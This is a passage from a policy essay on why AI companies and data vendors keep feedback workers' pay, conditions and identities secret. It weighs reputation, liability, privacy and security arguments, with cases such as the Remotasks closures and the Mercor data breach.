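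An AI company can use the same power to obtain information about workers. It could require each vendor to report the number of workers on a project, their countries, pay range and protections, and to accept an outside audit. A client that says it does not know what its vendors pay has therefore usually chosen not to ask. Anthropic's contracts already set minimum wellbeing standards for crowd-work vendors. Microsoft has assessed human rights in its AI supply chain and found risks of low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions, according to Silva.

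The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more lenient, since it generally gives credit to a company that cites a contract as its reason for withholding information. This makes sense for licensed data, because a publisher may refuse to sell its archive unless the buyer keeps the terms secret. For feedback work, the rule could reward an AI company for a clause it wrote itself. The researchers could ask which party requested the secrecy and whether that party declined to waive it.

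The Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belongs, wrote its guidelines on data work for the companies that buy that work. It recommends that buyers pay a living wage, try out a task on a small scale before launching it, and give workers a regular way to ask questions. The Partnership assumes that a buyer's decisions affect working conditions even when a vendor employs the workers. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a company can adopt them without publishing evidence that its vendors comply.

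Members of the US Congress also treated the buyers as responsible. In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal led a letter that asked AI companies, as well as Scale AI, about the pay and conditions of data workers. Such a letter puts pressure on companies but, unlike a subpoena, does not legally require them to answer.

### Reputation and liability

When an AI company could waive secrecy but chooses not to, critics most often infer that it wants to protect its reputation. The best evidence for this comes from a client outside the AI industry. After TIME's report on Facebook moderators in 2022, a subsidiary of the airline Lufthansa asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website. Lufthansa confirmed this to TIME's Billy Perrigo and said that the subsidiary had then stopped working with Sama. The episode shows that a client may hide a vendor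 to avoid bad publicity, but not that OpenAI or Meta has done so.

The Partnership on AI has suggested that companies also have a broader concern about their image. In a passage that Perrigo quotes, it said workers' precarious conditions may result from "efforts to hide AI's dependence on this large labor force". A product looks more impressive, and perhaps cheaper to expand, if customers believe that software does all the work. This explanation is harder to test, and it fits OpenAI's early conduct poorly, since the InstructGPT paper describes the company's contractors at length.

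AI companies may also withhold details because they fear legal liability. Silva notes that Google and Meta have both denied, in disputes with workers, that they were the employer. A company that collects wage data from its vendors, sets minimum pay rates and publishes the results may give a court evidence that it controls the work. Its lawyers could therefore advise it to know as little as possible. No AI company has given this reason for its silence, but it would explain why a company might prefer general standards to detailed records.

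Publishing details about the workers adds only a little to the legal risk the companies already face. Workers who sue can describe the software they used and the instructions they received, and a court may order the companies to produce their contracts. If Meta's system tracked Sama's workers as closely as Grace says, the tracking would be much stronger evidence of control than a published range of wages.

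## The arguments from worker privacy and security

One of the open questions Wan and colleagues list is when transparency is "genuinely at odds with other values". Privacy and security are the most obvious values that might conflict with it. Feedback workers might face abuse if the public knew their names, and an attacker who could reach them might steal a company's data or tamper with its models.

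None of the eight AI companies compared earlier cited workers' privacy, and only Google cited security, so the privacy argument and most of the security argument are inferred.

### How disclosure could harm workers

Feedback workers help decide how a chatbot answers questions about elections, religion and abortion. If their names were public, people who disliked an answer could harass them, and a government or lobby group could press them to favor its views. Most have no press office or lawyer to help them. Workers who label descriptions of sexual abuse, as Sama's did for OpenAI, may not want their families or future employers to know. In a country that punishes homosexuality, even a harmless answer about gay relationships could put the worker who wrote it at risk.

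These are good reasons to withhold names and any set of facts that points to one person. A vendor could report that the 36 people on a project earn between $2 and $4 an hour without revealing what any one of them earns, unless readers know who is paid the most. If that is obviously the team leader, the vendor can leave team leaders out of the range.

Now suppose the vendor publishes the age, sex and nationality of a team of 12:

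| Nationality | Women under 30 | Women 30 or over | Men under 30 | Men 30 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ugandan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanzanian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the cells contain only one person each. Anyone who has visited the office may know who the Tanzanian man is, so if the vendor added the average pay for each cell, it would be publishing his wage. In a workforce of 1,200 with the same proportions, each of those four cells would contain 100 people, and the averages would not reveal any one person's wage.

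Statistical agencies handle small groups by merging categories and leaving out any count below a minimum, such as five. They also check that readers can't recover a missing number by subtraction. If the vendor reported 12 workers, of whom nine were Kenyan and two Ugandan, readers could still work out the missing count for the one Tanzanian. The vendor could safely publish little more than the team's total and the fact that most members are Kenyan.

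Publishing average pay more than once can also reveal what one person earns. Suppose the 12 workers earn an average of $2.00 an hour, and the average rises to $2.10 after a thirteenth joins. If nobody else's pay has changed, the newcomer earns $3.30 an hour (13 × $2.10 − 12 × $2.00). Rounding both averages to the nearest 50 cents would prevent this calculation.

These methods make the figures less exact, but a company with thousands of workers loses little by using them. Even a small survey can combine anonymity with useful statistics. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers. It gives the respondents' median wage ($15 an hour), gender and race while keeping most of them anonymous. It also reports that only three of the 42 respondents with disabilities had an accommodation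 at work. Because the respondents came from 28 vendors, that small number doesn't reveal who the three were.

### Non-disclosure agreements

If the secrecy existed for the workers' benefit, companies could let them waive it. Instead, workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement that stops them from discussing it outside the platform, according to *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026).

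Platforms also withhold information from the workers. Dias, a Brazilian journalist who spent a year mapping these platforms, found that listings often give a project's nickname but not the client's name. One project on the Telus platform, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Another paid people in six countries for photos and videos of their identity documents, including passports. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9 and Mexicans $7. The listing did not say where the documents would go.

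These workers supplied data instead of judging a model's answers, but they used the same kind of platform as feedback workers. Hiding the client made their privacy worse, because they could not decide whether to trust the company that would receive a copy of their passport.

Some workers have used their own privacy rights to seek more disclosure. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union asked their employers for any personal data held about them, hoping to uncover the hidden networks of firms behind the work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*.

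As Dias recounts, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in February 2026 that the data vendor Appen supplied Big Safari, a secret US military unit. Gig workers in Africa had helped the US military without knowing it. "They were secretive about the ultimate goal," said one person who had worked for Appen. Someone who objects to military work, or who could be in danger for helping a foreign army, can't refuse a job on those grounds without knowing its purpose. Even the label "defense" would have let workers decline without revealing the unit's name, which a secret unit has an obvious reason to keep out of a task listing.

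Nondisclosure agreements have a proper use in protecting the content of tasks. Feedback workers may see unreleased products, or conversations in which a user mentions an illness or a debt, and those users did not agree to let strangers discuss their lives. An agreement can protect this information without covering a worker's own pay, hours or access to counseling.

Appen's terms bar workers from joining outside groups or chats "to discuss confidential information". Under a narrow reading, workers can still compare wages. But someone who is unsure what counts as confidential, and who could lose the work at any time, may say nothing. In the United States, federal labor law generally protects employees who discuss their pay with each other, but not independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the people AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed.

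Workers who talk to journalists and researchers often ask for privacy. AWU-CWA and TechEquity withheld most names to protect people from retaliation. These workers wanted the public to know about their conditions without losing their jobs. If vendors published wages and protections, fewer workers would have to take that risk.

Vendors already share workers' identities for business reasons. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) says that the platform, which belongs to Scale AI, may ask workers for a government identity document and share their personal information with clients to show that it has checked who they are. It may also share personal information with advertising networks for its own marketing. The identity checks have a reasonable purpose, but a platform that can identify workers to its clients can hardly cite privacy as a reason to withhold average pay.

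### The Remotasks closures

Scale AI has cited security on record to explain why it closed a platform to some workers, but not why it withheld information. In March 2024 it cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan from the platform, Remotasks. It also blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India, Poland, Thailand and Vietnam. A spokesperson told the news site Rest of World that the closures were for "enhanced security protocols", according to journalist Jon Gold's summary of the site's report. Many workers found out only when they tried to log in. The spokesperson blamed the lack of warning on an administrative error.

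Scale may have been worried about account fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts split the pay with others, usually in poorer countries, who do the tasks for them. AlgorithmWatch found a WhatsApp group named "Remotask Accounts", but no sign that the platform was involved. A vendor that doesn't know who is doing the work can't test that person's skills or control who sees a client's data.

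However, the spokesperson's phrase doesn't mention fraud or any other threat. Closing a whole country is also a crude way to stop impostors, because it shuts out honest workers and gives them a reason to rent someone else's account.

Remotasks shut down thousands of workers' accounts in African countries, according to *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024), a collection of interviews by a former Remotasks worker. One user complained online of losing a $45 balance along with the account, according to The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*. Two years later, Okeke (2026) wrote in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable platforms were still shutting Nigerians out.

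Scale could have told workers what kind of problem it had found and how to appeal, without explaining how to evade its checks. Because it cited security only in general terms, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was responding to a threat or leaving a market.

### Attacks through workers and vendors

The security argument is that attackers who knew who graded a model's answers could bribe, threaten or impersonate those workers, or get hired alongside them. They could then steal confidential material or add harmful examples to the training data (data poisoning). Attackers who knew all of a company's vendors could also target the one with the weakest defenses.

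In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) warns that a foreign competitor could invest in a vendor to learn AI developers' secrets, much as Scale AI's clients feared that Meta would. If American developers came to depend on vendors that a competitor controlled, those vendors could poison the developers' data or cut off the supply.

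Hiding vendors' names from the public would do little to prevent espionage by a vendor's investors or owners, because they already know which company they have bought. Hovde proposes that the US government learn more about the important vendors, their investors and their partnerships. The white paper also came with a public spreadsheet of annotation companies and their customers, so Hovde, who takes espionage seriously, evidently did not think such a list would help spies much.

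Secrecy can also hide the relationships that worry Hovde. Mercor, an American vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These plans are not evidence of a leak, and many American vendors already serve the Chinese market. But officials and customers can't ask how Mercor will keep its clients' projects apart unless they know about the plans.

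Security is a strong reason to withhold lists of individual workers and details of how a vendor checks identities or stores data. It is a weak reason to withhold the names of large vendors, many of which SOMO found in public sources, and it hardly applies to average wages. Low pay may itself be a security risk, since a bribe is more tempting to someone who earns $2 an hour. Publishing wages would let clients and critics notice that risk.

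### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their software to AI services. The code collected login credentials from companies that installed it. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Lapsus$, a hacking group known for extortion, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the hackers might also have obtained clients' datasets and information about secret projects.

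Mercor's major clients were publicly known, which may have made it more attractive to extortionists, since a company that worked for OpenAI and Anthropic would stand out among thousands with stolen credentials. But the malicious code affected companies because they used LiteLLM, so keeping Mercor's client list secret would not have kept the code out.

Mercor said the damage to its customers was limited because many of them have the work done on their own platforms instead of Mercor's systems, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. If so, keeping the work off Mercor's systems protected these clients better than secrecy did. Mercor could also describe this protection publicly without weakening it.

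A company can also describe many of its security measures without revealing the design of its systems or the details of its fraud checks. For example, it can say that it verifies workers' identities, limits what each person can see and checks finished data for tampering.

Some of Mercor's workers fared worse in the breach than its clients. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25, told recipients that the breach had affected their personal information and offered them free credit monitoring. Mercor said that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud. That phrase is hard to judge without a number, since 1% of five million is 50,000 people. The breach also shows that data theft is a larger privacy risk to workers than the publication of a pay range, since a stolen identity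 document can do them far more harm.

It is unclear whether secrecy had hidden weak controls at Mercor. The attack alone does not prove carelessness, because it affected so many companies. Several lawsuits allege that Mercor monitored contractors' activity and shared data with clients, which Mercor denies. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security review. However, Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that in July Mercor still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and was discussing an investment at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value in October.

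Dias's research on Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen gives clearer evidence of secrecy hiding a problem. The workers had to evaluate 40 posts an hour, about 90 seconds each, without adequate training. Many used ChatGPT to classify the posts, so the judgments Meta was buying from people were partly a chatbot's, even though nobody had attacked the system. The training materials were confidential, NDAs kept the workers quiet, and both companies declined to answer Dias's questions. Dias found out about the ChatGPT use by contacting workers directly and joining their online groups.

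### Confidential reporting to a regulator

Companies could confidentially give regulators information that is too sensitive to publish but still needs an outside check. Hovde proposes this for vendor ownership. Foreign investments in American annotation companies would require a filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews such deals for security risks. The filings would not cover wages or working conditions.

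A similar rule for feedback work could require AI companies to report their vendors, the number of workers in each country, pay ranges, protections and the results of security audits. The regulator could check these reports against a sample of payslips with the names removed, then publish totals for the whole industry. These totals would also protect privacy, because a team of 12 would be counted within a national total.

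Massachusetts already posts online the data breach notices that companies submit to the state, including the one from Mercor.

Confidential reporting has drawbacks. A regulator that held every company's vendor list would be a target for hackers. An American agency could demand records from OpenAI or Meta, but it would have difficulty inspecting an office in Nairobi and might lack the staff to act on the records it received. Workers could not use a confidential file to compare employers or find out whose model they were training, so the method works better for auditing security than for addressing wages. Workers would also need a clear right to speak to the regulator despite an NDA. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rely mainly on what the companies told it.
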